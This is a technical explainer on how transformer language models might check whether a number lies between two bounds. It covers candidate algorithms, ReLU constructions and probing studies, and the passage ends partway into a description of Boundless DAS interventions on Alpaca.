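# How neural networks check whether a number lies in a range, and how the mechanism is verified

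## What an interval check is and how a network could compute one

An interval check determines whether a number x lies between a lower bound L and an upper bound U, that is, whether L ≤ x ≤ U. A programmer can write this check in one line of code. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, contains no such line, yet it often answers these questions correctly, so its learned weights must somehow compute the answer. Finding out how is a small problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe the inside of a trained network as an algorithm a person can follow. The problem suits the field because each question has a definite right answer and there are only a handful of sensible algorithms, which researchers can write down beforehand and test against one another.

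Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, on this task in *Interpretability at Scale*. The prompt tells the model to answer yes only if an item costs between two dollar amounts, and then gives a price. With bounds of 1.30 and 8.55, the right answer is Yes for 3.50 and No for 9.50. This appears to be the only published test of a full two-sided check inside a language model. Most other evidence concerns one-sided comparison, either x ≥ L (the lower-bound check) or x ≤ U (the upper-bound check). A number passes an interval check only if it passes both, but a model that does one-sided comparisons well could combine their results in several ways, or check the interval without them.

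### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a manual for writing algorithms into a transformer's weights by hand, gives the standard definitions. The vector at each position starts as a code for the token plus a code for its place in the text. Each layer then adds the output of an attention step, followed by the output of a feed-forward network, or MLP. Because the layers only add to this vector, researchers picture it as a channel, the residual stream, that each layer reads from and writes to. In Alpaca, the stream has 4,096 numbers at each position and passes through 32 layers.

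Only attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position, takes its dot product with a key vector at each available position, and returns a weighted average of what those positions hold, with the largest weight where the dot product is largest. In a model that generates text, a head can use only the current position and earlier ones. Each MLP neuron acts at a single position, where it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and adds some multiple of the result back into the stream. After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For the price task, only the scores of "Yes" and "No" matter.

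The bounds come before the price, x, in the prompt, so nothing computed at their positions can depend on x. The comparison has to happen at the price's tokens or later, after attention heads have carried information about the bounds, 1.30 and 8.55, forward.

### Why the first differing digit matters

Numbers enter the model as strings, and models differ in how they split those strings into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that early Llama models and Qwen give every digit its own token, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models have single tokens for all numbers of one to three digits. *Tokenization counts* (2024) describes the same three-digit chunks, split from left to right, in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), going from 99 to 100 adds a token in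 Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but not in Llama-3. Alpaca is a fine-tuned early Llama, so it receives 3.50 as the tokens "3", ".", "5" and "0".

When each digit is a separate token, the first digit at which two numbers of the same format differ determines which is larger. *Recursion of Thought* (2023) describes a procedure for whole numbers that compares the digit counts, then the leading digits, and repeats on the remaining digits if the leading ones tie. For 153 and 159, the first two digits match, and 153 is smaller because 3 < 9. Prices with one digit before the point and two after it always have equal length, so their digit counts don't need comparing. The units digit of 3.50 is enough to place it above 1.30 and below 8.55. Placing 8.60 above 8.55 also requires the tenths digit, because both prices have 8 in the units place and first differ in the tenths, 6 against 5.

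Such ties occur in one prompt in five. Wu and colleagues drew amounts uniformly from 0.00 to 9.99 and kept the bounds at least 2.50 apart, so the two bounds never share a units digit, and a price drawn independently of them has a one-in-five chance of matching one of their units digits. A model that used only the units digit could answer the other four prompts in five correctly, so respectable accuracy on this task does not by itself show that a model uses the digits after the decimal point.

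Longer tokens can also cause errors with decimals. Many models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the tokens, because after the tie at 9 the comparison is between "11" and "9", and 11 is the larger whole number. Tokens cannot be the full explanation, though. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets 9.8 against 9.11 wrong every time in its chat format and right every time in a plain question format, although the two numbers are written identically in both. These examples are one-sided comparisons rather than interval checks, and prices with two decimals avoid the error because their decimal parts are the same length.

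### Candidate algorithms

Let A be the result of the lower-bound check and B the result of the upper-bound check, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Wu and colleagues describe four algorithms that Alpaca might follow. In the most obvious one, the model computes both A and B, then answers Yes if both are 1 and No otherwise. For the number 3.50 and the range 1.30 to 8.55, A = 1 because 3.50 ≥ 1.30 and B = 1 because 3.50 ≤ 8.55, so the answer is Yes. A simpler variant computes only A as an intermediate result and compares the number with the upper bound in the final step.

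A third algorithm measures distance from the middle of the interval. The midpoint m is (1.30 + 8.55)/2 = 4.925 and the half-width h is (8.55 − 1.30)/2 = 3.625. The price lies |3.50 − 4.925| = 1.425 from the midpoint, which is no more than 3.625, so the answer is Yes. For a price of 9.50, the distance is 4.575, so the answer is No. The fourth algorithm, which Wu and colleagues call bracket identity, carries the two bounds forward as a single bundle and does all the comparing at the output. It mainly represents the hypothesis that no useful intermediate result exists.

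A network could also check the sign of (x − L)(U − x), a method not on their list. Inside the interval, both factors are positive. With L = 1.30 and U = 8.55, x = 3.50 gives 2.20 × 5.05 = 11.11. At x = 9.50, the second factor is negative, and the product is 8.20 × (−0.95) = −7.79.

These algorithms are closer relatives than they look. Expanding the product gives

(x − L)(U − x) = h² − (x − m)²,

or 13.140625 − 2.030625 = 11.11 for the price of 3.50. The sign of the product therefore answers the same question as the midpoint test, with squares in place of an absolute value. There is a similar identity for the midpoint test itself:

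h − |x − m| = min(x − L, U − x).

Both sides equal 2.20 here, the distance from the price to the nearer bound. One can read the midpoint test as a logical AND that works on the two margins, 2.20 and 5.05, without first converting each to a 0 or 1.

The candidates give the same answer on every prompt with L ≤ U, so testing accuracy on those prompts cannot distinguish them, but they compute different intermediate values. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows how to test for that difference experimentally. It treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models, with the network as the far more detailed one. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value. A basic intervention overrides a variable's rule and holds the variable at a chosen value. The algorithm is a faithful description of the network if interventions on its variables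 and the corresponding interventions on the network's activations have matching effects.

### The state in which both checks fail

Suppose the lower-bound check fails. Then x < L, and since L ≤ U, x is also below U, so the upper-bound check passes. By the same reasoning, a price that fails the upper-bound check passes the lower one. At least one check always passes, and A + B is always 1 or 2. It follows that

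A ∧ B = A + B − 1

on every valid input. A network need not compute a conjunction at all, because adding the two bits and subtracting a constant gives the same result.

| State | A | B | A ∧ B | A + B − 1 | Answer from the sign of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside (3.50) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Too low (0.90) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Too high (9.50) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Both fail (no valid input) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Yes |

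Only the last row distinguishes the three rules, and no price produces it. An experimenter can produce it with an interchange intervention, which runs the model on one input (the base) while setting a variable to the value it takes on another (the source). With 0.90 as the base, 9.50 as the source and the same bounds, the correct answer to both prompts is No. Copying only A from source to base gives A = 1 and B = 1, so the two-check algorithm predicts a Yes. This prediction is strong because copying the final answer or the whole price would leave the output at No. If the roles are swapped, the base 9.50 has B = 0 and the source 0.90 supplies A = 0, so both checks fail, as in the last row.

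When both checks fail, a true conjunction gives No. The sum also gives No if the model compares it with a threshold between 0 and 1, although the sum is further below the threshold than any natural input could put it. Two negative factors multiply to a positive number, so a network that used the product would answer Yes. But training never put the model in this state, so it never penalised a wrong answer there. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses small constructed networks to show that this sort of intervention can be harmless or can activate pathways that are inactive on all ordinary inputs. An unexpected answer in the both-fail state is therefore weak evidence against the two-check algorithm on real prices, and an expected answer may depend partly on pathways that real prices never activate.

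A prompt that gives the bounds in reverse order comes close to the same state. If someone asks whether 3.50 lies between 8.55 and 1.30, and the model takes the first amount as the lower bound, both checks fail and the conjunction gives No. The product is still 11.11, because swapping L and U doesn't change it. But this prompt breaks the condition L ≤ U, and a model might put the bounds in order first.

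### Building the checks from ReLU units

A one-sided check jumps from 0 to 1, and ReLU units produce only continuous functions made of straight pieces. They can, however, make the jump steep. *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (2025) uses the difference of two units,

ReLU(z/δ) − ReLU(z/δ − 1),

which is 0 for z ≤ 0, rises in a straight line between 0 and δ, and stays at 1 from there on. The first unit starts the climb and the second cancels it once the function has reached 1. With z = x − L this version fails a price exactly at the bound. Yang and colleagues also give the version that passes it, with the ramp moved to the left of zero:

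step(z) = [ReLU(z + ε) − ReLU(z)] / ε.

Prices are in whole cents, so setting ε = 0.01 makes this soft step exact for the task. A price of 1.30 gives z = 0 and a result of 1, a price of 1.29 gives z = −0.01 and a result of 0, and no price falls on the ramp between them.

Two such steps and the identity A ∧ B = A + B − 1 give the whole interval check:

100 × [ReLU(x − L + 0.01) − ReLU(x − L) + ReLU(U − x + 0.01) − ReLU(U − x)] − 1.

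For 3.50, the bracket equals 2.21 − 2.20 + 5.06 − 5.05 = 0.02, and the result is 1. For 9.50, the last two terms are zero, the bracket equals 0.01, and the result is 0. Four neurons in a single MLP layer can compute this if the residual stream at that position already holds x, L and U as plain magnitudes. Attention heads and earlier layers would have to compute those magnitudes from the digits.

The usual construction needs more depth. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) computes the conjunction of two bits as ReLU(u + v − 1). The outer ReLU takes bits that are already computed, so it belongs to a later layer. It only changes the result when both comparisons fail, turning −1 into 0. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) likewise proves that one transformer block can simulate a comparison or a conjunction, so a network that does one and then the other needs at least two blocks. Because a number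 can't fail both comparisons when the bounds are valid, a trained network could skip the second step.

A trained network's ramps need not be one cent wide. With ε = 0.50, a price of 1.10, which is too low, would get a lower-bound score of 0.6 instead of 0. A network with ramps this wide would make nearly all its mistakes near the bounds.

The midpoint test takes even less computation. Since |x − m| = ReLU(x − m) + ReLU(m − x), two neurons are enough to compute the signed margin h − |x − m|, whose sign shows whether x is in the range. Saving computation is therefore no reason to expect a model to use two separate checks. The product is harder to compute because plain ReLU layers cannot multiply two varying quantities exactly. Yang and colleagues approximate the product xy with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, as √(π/2) × [GELU(x + y) − GELU(x) − GELU(y)], with an error of at most ¼(|x| + |y|)³.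 For factors of 2.20 and 5.05, that bound is about 95, which is too large to be useful when the product is 11.11. Dividing both factors by 100 first reduces the bound to about 9 per cent of the scaled product, which is small enough to determine the sign.

Many newer models can multiply more easily because their MLP layers have multiplication built in. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) notes that modern language models use functions such as SwiGLU, in which one weighted sum scales, or gates, another. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) proves that the ReLU version of such a gated layer can multiply exactly. Two gated neurons are enough, since a × ReLU(b) − a × ReLU(−b) = ab. The product algorithm is therefore a realistic candidate in these models, although Wu and colleagues did not include it among their hypotheses.

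### Straight and curved number codes

So far, we have treated x as a plain magnitude. But a network represents x as an activation vector, and what the network can do with x in one step depends on the path that vector follows as x grows.

In the simplest case, the path is a straight line, and the vector moves the same distance along it for every extra cent. Any weighted sum of the activations then has the form αx + β, and comparing it with a threshold splits the prices into a lower part and an upper part. This is enough to check a price against one fixed bound, but not to check whether it lies between two. Suppose 3.50 is inside the interval and 0.90 and 9.50 are outside it. The score for 3.50 is a weighted average of the other two scores, with about 70 per cent of the weight on the score for 0.90 and 30 per cent on the score for 9.50. If both outside prices score below the threshold, so does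 3.50. To check an interval, a network with a straight code therefore needs two threshold comparisons or a nonlinear step such as the absolute value.

Bend the line and the obstacle disappears. Suppose the code holds x in one direction and x² in another, so that the prices lie along a parabola. The weighted sum

−x² + 9.85x − 11.115

equals 11.11 at 3.50, −3.06 at 0.90 and −7.79 at 9.50. It is the product (x − L)(U − x) multiplied out, with 9.85 = L + U and 11.115 = LU, and on this code it is a linear readout. In the picture, a straight line drawn through the points for 1.30 and 8.55 has the inside prices on one side and the outside prices on the other.

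*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers this as a reason why networks might bend their codes. If a curve winds through enough dimensions, a linear projection can read off any polynomial in x up to a given degree, and each layer passes linear projections to the next. Besides a parabola, a circular arc shorter than a full turn also works, because a chord cuts off exactly one stretch of it. But a gently bent arc stays close to its chord, so noise in the activations could easily push a price across.

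A curved code makes it possible in principle to check an interval with one cut, but some component has to place that cut. The weights in the readout above, 9.85 and −11.115, depend on the bounds. In the price task, the bounds change from prompt to prompt while the network's weights stay fixed, so a fixed cut can check only one interval. To test against bounds stated in the prompt, the model has to multiply a quantity that depends on x by one that depends on L and U. Gated neurons can do this, and so can attention, which takes the dot product of a query computed from the price and a key computed from a bound.

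A network's code for a number can be curved even when a linear regression fits it well. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text, part of a one-sided check against a maximum width. A linear regression on the residual stream predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, yet the code was a twisting curve in about six dimensions. A good linear fit shows that one direction tracks the number, but the code may also bend in other directions, and those directions would let a single cut isolate an interval.

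### Looking inside the model

Researchers use four basic methods to find out which of these possibilities a trained model follows. The least intrusive is probing. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a quantity, such as the bit A, from the activations at some layer and position. A successful probe shows that the information is there in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports a wide gap of this kind in one-sided comparison. A linear classifier recovered which of two numbers was larger from the models' activations over 90 per cent of the time, while the same models, when asked, answered correctly only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. In an interval check, probes are also harder to interpret because A = 0 guarantees B = 1, so the two bits are correlated and a probe trained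 on one will partly pick up the other.

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. If a state from the 3.50 run turns the No for 9.50 into a Yes, that state carries something that affects the answer. The experimenter can't tell from this swap alone what that something is, because the two prompts differ in the price, in B, in the distance from the midpoint and in the sign of the product. To separate these, the experimenter needs prompts for which the hypotheses predict different results, such as the pair 0.90 and 9.50, and a way to copy one variable without the rest.

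Causal tracing repeats the patch across layers and token positions and maps where it changes the output. For the price task, this map could show where information about the bounds reaches the price tokens. The method locates relevant information but does not identify the rule the model applies to it. It can also miss information that the model holds in several places, since patching one copy leaves the others intact.

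In ablation, the experimenter removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. If the model then fails at the task, it depended on that component under the conditions of the test. This does not establish what the component computes, because the model would fail without a head that only carries the digits of 8.55 forward and also without a neuron that checks the upper bound. If the answer does not change, the component may still contribute, since another component may do the same job or compensate when the first is removed.

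## What probes read from a model's number representations

A network can check whether 3.50 lies between 1.30 and 8.55 only if its activations carry some information about the size of each number. Probes show how much of that information is easy to read, and in what form. Most probing studies cover the size of single numbers or one-sided comparisons, so they provide more evidence about the components of an interval check than about the check itself.

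### Training a probe for numeric value

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, used a typical recipe. They gave Mistral-7B and two Llama-2 models 9,000 addition questions of the form "What is the sum of a and b?", with 1,000 questions for each number length from two to ten digits. At every layer, they recorded the residual stream h at the last digit of each number. They then fitted a weight vector w and a constant c that minimise

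Σ (log₂ x − w·h − c)² + λ|w|²

over 80 per cent of the questions. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for a probe with thousands of inputs to fit noise. The target is the logarithm because the numbers run from 10 to nearly 10 billion, and on the raw scale the longest ones would swamp the rest. So the "linearly" in the title describes how the probe reads the activations, and the quantity it reads is the logarithm of the value.

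Zhu and colleagues scored each probe on held-out questions. R², the share of the variation in log₂ x that the probe explains, was high at every layer, including the first. But at every layer, fewer than half of the predictions were within 1 per cent of the true number. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe. For a price near 8.55, an error of 1 per cent is about nine cents, enough to put 8.60 on the wrong side of the bound.

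A probe could get a high R² on this dataset by counting digits, because digit count alone explains about 99 per cent of the variation in log₂ x if the numbers are spread evenly within each length. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the probe came close to doing this, giving similar predictions for numbers of the same length. By layer 10, the predictions followed the actual values closely. Digit count would not help predict prices from 0.00 to 9.99, which all have the same length.

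### Compressed scales and separate digits

A probe is trained to find the direction that best predicts its target, which can hide how the model itself spaces the numbers. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of finding a number line in the activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without using the numbers' values. Partial least squares (PLS) finds the direction that varies most closely with those values. The researchers took groups of numbers near successive powers of ten and measured the ratio of each gap between neighbouring groups to the gap before it. This ratio is 10 on an evenly spaced scale and 1 on a logarithmic scale, where all the gaps are equal. A ratio below 1 means even stronger compression.

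With PCA, the ratio was 0.83 in Llama-2-7B, 0.58 in GPT-2 Large and 1.05 in Mistral-7B. With PLS, it was 2.62, 1.15 and 14.87 respectively, the last with a very wide margin of error. Mistral's numbers look logarithmic by one method and closer to evenly spaced by the other. AlQuabeh and colleagues trust PCA more, because PLS pulls the spacing towards the values it is fitted to predict.

Longer numbers also take up more tokens in many models, so the researchers repeated the test with random strings of letters of matching lengths. In Llama-2-7B, the letter strings had a much lower rank correlation than numbers (0.45 against 0.97). In Pythia-2.8B, they nearly matched numbers in both rank correlation (0.89 against 0.94) and compression (0.53 against 0.54), so some of the apparent compression in that model may come from the length of the string. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*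 (2026) attributes 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in distances between number representations to logarithmic size and 8 to 15 per cent to digit count.

A logarithmic scale keeps the numbers in order, so a threshold on it can still perform a one-sided check, but the check is less precise for larger numbers. Noise that blurs prices by one cent around 1.30 would blur them by about 6.6 cents around 8.55. A model that relied on such a scale should make more mistakes within a few cents of the upper bound than within a few cents of the lower one.

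Digits offer a way around this loss of precision. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained a separate probe for each digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each probe maps the activations to a point on a circle, where the digit t sits at

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)),

so that 9 is next to 0. The probes learned from 1,800 numbers between 1 and 2,000, and Levy and Geva tested them on the other 200. On average over the layers from the third onwards, the probes recovered every digit correctly for 91 per cent of numbers in Llama and 92 per cent in Mistral. A single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each whole number, succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. Llama 3 does not split numbers into single digits, so its digit code can't simply be a copy of the tokens.

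Errors in one-sided comparison also suggest that models don't compare noisy magnitudes. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to pick the larger of two numbers that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. A model that compared noisy magnitudes should do much better when the hundreds digits differ than when the units digits do, but Llama was right 92 per cent of the time for hundreds, 97 for tens and 94 for units.

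A circular digit code would suit an interval check well. With bounds of 1.30 and 8.55, a price whose units digit is between 2 and 7 is inside the interval. Those six digits are consecutive on the circle, so one straight line separates them from 8, 9, 0 and 1. Prices starting with 0 or 9 are outside, and only those starting with 1 or 8 require checking another digit. As with the parabola, the right line depends on the bounds. Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers, so we don't know whether the digits after a decimal point have the same code.

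A model may well encode both a number's rough magnitude and its exact digits, which would explain why probes recover both. Levy and Geva say their results do not rule out other, redundant representations.

### Reading the result of a comparison

*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) tested for both recalled numbers and the result of comparing them, since a model can represent two numbers without comparing them. It used one-sided comparisons such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", which require the model to recall both numbers because neither appears in the prompt. A PLS probe with five components predicted birth years, death years and latitudes from Llama 3 8B's activations at each name, with R² above 0.8 for each. Another probe, at the last token of the question, predicted whether the correct answer was Yes or No. It was almost perfect for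 births and deaths but weaker for latitude, where the model answered only 56 per cent of questions correctly even with the best prompt.

That Yes/No result is hard to interpret because the probe is applied at the last token, just before the model answers. Whenever the model is right, the probe can predict the correct answer by reading the word the model is about to produce. A probe for "inside the interval" at the end of the price prompt would have the same problem.

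Yuchi and colleagues studied a comparison that models often get wrong. One number is in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?". They built 11,200 such pairs, with equal numbers for each length from two to nine digits, and held out 1,600 for testing. They then trained three kinds of linear probe on seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

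- a magnitude probe, which predicts log₂ of each number from its last token
- a ratio probe, which predicts log₂(a/b) from the last token of the question
- a comparison classifier, which predicts from that same last token whether a is larger than b.

In Mistral-7B, the magnitude probe had a median error of about 2.3 per cent, even when it had to handle both ordinary decimals and scientific notation. But a probe trained only on decimals did much worse on scientific notation (R² = 0.56), and one trained only on scientific notation did even worse on decimals (R² = 0.34). On numbers from real scientific papers, the median error rose to 19 per cent.

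Yuchi and colleagues then ranked each pair by comparing the two predicted magnitudes. Accuracy fell once the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and was no better than chance when they differed by less than about 15 per cent. The median error of 2.3 per cent, which came from the best layer of one model, should be small enough to rank many of those pairs, so it probably overstates how accurate magnitude probes are in general.

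If the same limits applied to prices, a check built on what these probes recover would be unreliable over much of the range from 0.00 to 9.99. With bounds of 1.30 and 8.55, about three-quarters of the prices in that range are within a factor of two of a bound, and more than a quarter are within 15 per cent.

The comparison classifier also lost accuracy on close pairs, but it was generally more accurate than the magnitude probe, and much more accurate in four of the seven models. The ratio probe beat the comparison of two separate magnitudes in every model, but it matched the classifier only in the remaining three. The classifier may be reading little more than an approximate difference in size in those three models. In the other four, the activations seem to contain the result of an actual comparison, which is how Yuchi and colleagues interpret them. This is the best probing evidence so far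 that a model computes something like one of the two bits in an interval check.

### The gap between answers and probes

The table shows how far each model's own answers fell short of the classifier. The models answered after seeing one worked example, and the last two columns give their accuracy after two kinds of fine-tuning. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Answers | Probe | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with probe loss |
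|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

Part of the gap comes from the prompt. Llama-2 always chose the number in the same position as the correct answer in the worked example, and when Yuchi and colleagues swapped the order in the example, its choice switched too. More examples helped every model, although the small ones still scored near chance when the numbers were within about 7 per cent of each other. The probes also used activations from a prompt with no worked example, so the two accuracies in each row come from slightly different inputs. The same models compared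 numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation, as they are in the price task, so a gap this wide may not exist there.

Timing may explain some of the rest. The most accurate magnitude probes for scientific notation were near the top of the network, and Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the information arrives there too late to be used in the comparison. Among the seven models, those with better probe results in the first three layers tended to give better answers, which fits this explanation, but seven is a small sample.

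For the last column of the table, Yuchi and colleagues trained each model both to answer correctly and to make the comparison easier for a probe to read. Average accuracy was 94.8 per cent, compared with 91.6 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, although Llama-3.1 did slightly worse. They take this as evidence that better internal representations lead to better answers. However, fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and they acknowledge that they never changed a representation while a model was running to see whether the answer changed too.

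### Control tasks and unused information

A probe with thousands of weights can find patterns that have little to do with the quantity it is meant to read. A control task, an idea associated with John Hewitt and Percy Liang, checks for this by training the same kind of probe on labels that there is no reason to expect the model to represent. If the probe does nearly as well on those labels, its success on the real ones is little evidence that the model represents the quantity.

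Zhu and colleagues paired each addition question with a random third number that had as many digits as the other two but never appeared in the prompt. This is a good control because a probe can still predict the random number's length, which accounts for most of a high R², so any advantage on the numbers in the question must come from something beyond length. The probes consistently predicted the numbers in the question better than the random one, but until the second number, b, appeared in the text, they predicted it about as poorly as the random number.

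A model may not use the information a probe reads, even if that information passes a control task. In the addition study, probes could read the value of the first number at every later token in the question. Zhu and colleagues replaced the activations at tokens between and after the numbers, one position at a time, with activations from a question whose first number was 9999. Mistral's answer hardly changed, except when they patched the last token, where the result itself appears. Copies of the value at most positions seem to play no part in the sum, though patching one position leaves the other copies in place.

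They also found information the model uses and information it doesn't use in the same vector. In 5678 + 1234 = 6912, a probe at the digit 7 can read the partial number 567. When they patched in the layer 8 activations from the 9999 run at that position, a probe could read 999 there. If the model used the partial number, the patch should have changed the first three digits of 5678. Instead the answer became 6932, which is 5698 + 1234, so only the 7 had changed to a 9.

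For an interval check, a price or bound that a probe can read at the final token is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism. The model may compute the decision at the price's own digits without using the copies at later tokens.

### Steering along the directions that probes find

Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe reads by pushing the activations along the probe's direction and watching the output. Zhu and colleagues did this for the predicted sum in Mistral-7B, adding a vector of fixed length in six consecutive layers. When they steered layers 14 to 19, the output increased as intended in 73 per cent of 1,000 tests. This gives only crude control over the output, because any increase counted as a success. In one example, the correct answer of 6455 became 12515.

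Levy and Geva tried to change a number by an exact amount inside Llama 3 8B. They gave the model prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the activations for one digit along both axes of its circle, which should shift that digit by five places and turn 375 into 325, for example. The model produced exactly the intended number in 15 per cent of cases for the hundreds digit, 10 per cent for the tens and 15 per cent for the units. Steering along a single magnitude direction produced it less than 1 per cent of the time. The digit code therefore influences the output, but most attempts failed. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may hold other representations, or that it had already passed on some information before layer 3, where they intervened.

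El-Shangiti and colleagues pushed the activations at the second person's name along the main birth-year or death-year direction, which changed Llama's Yes/No answers to comparison questions more often than a random push did. Steering by birth year also worked in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. For latitude, the advantage over a random push was small. The effect occurred mostly in the first half of the layers, as expected if the model extracts the year from the name early on.

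Their measure counts every changed answer, in either direction. Making Messi's birth year later should only change the answer to "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" from No to Yes. Counting only changes in the predicted direction would give stronger evidence that the model compares the two years, because an intervention that merely disrupts the model could change answers either way.

### How to probe an interval check

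There appears to be no published probe for whether a number lies between two bounds stated in the prompt. The closest work is *Do Language Models Understand Measurements?*, in which Park, Ryu and Choi (2022) tested whether models can tell if a medical reading, such as 85 mg/dL of glucose, is normal or abnormal. This check also involves two bounds, but the prompt doesn't state them, so the model must have learned them in training. They froze each model and trained only its output layer. With BioBERT, a model trained on biomedical text, accuracy was 87.0 per cent for numbers in the training range and 64.2 per cent on a test set with a wider range. Answering "normal" every time would have scored 65.9 per cent on the wider set. The output layer had probably learned which readings go with which label, and the result is little evidence of how a model would use bounds it has just read.

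A probe for the price task needs separate labels for "above L", "below U" and "inside". It also needs prices very close to each bound, where a rough magnitude is not enough to give the right answer.

| Price, with bounds 1.30 and 8.55 | Above L | Below U | Inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8.55 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8.56 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bounds should vary as well, so that the probe can't learn a fixed list of prices. For example, a price of 3.50 is above a lower bound of 3.49 but below one of 3.51. Each pair of bounds should have as many prices inside as outside. Otherwise, a probe for "inside" can do well just by reading the interval's width.

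Even with good data, a linear probe's success on "above L" would not show that the model had compared x with L. If the residual stream holds x along one direction and L along another, the probe can do the subtraction and apply its own threshold. To rule this out, one can predict x and L separately, compare the predictions, and see whether a direct classifier does better on close pairs, as it did in four of Yuchi and colleagues' seven models. "Inside" is harder for a probe to compute, since no weighted sum of x, L and U separates inside from outside. A linear probe that classifies it correctly near both bounds would suggest that the model performs a nonlinear step or represents numbers along a curve.

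The overlap between the labels also makes it hard to know which one a probe has learned, but researchers can use the overlap to design a test. Suppose a researcher trains the "above L" probe only on prices that are too low or inside the range. On those prices, "above L" and "inside" are the same label, so the probe could have learned either. The researcher then tests the probe on prices that are too high. For 9.50, a probe that reads the lower-bound check should return a pass, and one that reads "inside" should return a fail. The "below U" probe needs to be trained on prices that are inside or too high, then tested on prices that are too low.

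As a control task, the researcher can label each price by comparing it with bounds taken from a different prompt. A probe may still score well, because a high price is above most lower bounds. If prices and lower bounds were independent and evenly spread over the same range, a probe given only the price could get "above L" right 75 per cent of the time. Only accuracy above the control's score shows that the activations relate the price to the bounds in its own prompt.

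Steering the encoded price steadily upward from 0.90 should then change the answer once in a one-sided check but twice in an interval check, from No to Yes as the encoded price passes 1.30 and back to No after 8.55.

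## Swapping the lower-bound and upper-bound checks inside Alpaca

A probe can find a comparison result that the model never uses. To see whether Alpaca uses one, Wu and colleagues took the part of its internal state that might hold the result of the lower-bound check, overwrote it with the value from another prompt, and tested whether the answer changed as the algorithm predicts. They also tested both checks together and two rival algorithms. All of this evidence is about the two-sided interval check.

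### The price-tagging task

In Alpaca's prompt template, the price follows the instruction under its own heading, and the model answers with a single token. Every prompt in the researchers' published code is 82 tokens long, numbered 0 to 81. The price therefore always occupies the same positions, and the researchers can copy a state from one prompt into the same position in another.

Wu and colleagues set the bounds between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made too many errors on narrower and wider intervals, and they wanted to explain a behaviour it performed reliably. Within these limits it answered 85 per cent of prompts correctly, averaged over more than 300 samples of 1,000 prompts each. They also tried mathematics, logic and coding tasks on several open models of the time, but found few that the models did well. A one-sided question, such as whether something costs more than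 2.50 dollars, was unsuitable because it needs no intermediate step.

An accuracy of 85 per cent is below the roughly 90 per cent a model would get by comparing only units digits and guessing on ties. The experiment can therefore show that Alpaca represents something like "above the lower bound", but not that it places the boundary at the exact cent.

### How Boundless DAS works

The result of a check may be spread over many of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream, in which case it can't be transferred by copying individual numbers. Suppose a network stores a variable as the sum of two neurons, whose values are (1, 3) on the base prompt and (5, 1) on the source prompt. The variable is then 4 on the base and 6 on the source. Copying only the left neuron gives (5, 3), with a sum of 8, and copying only the right one gives (1, 1), with a sum of 2. Transferring only the variable requires setting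 the sum to 6 while keeping the base's difference of −2, which gives (2, 4).

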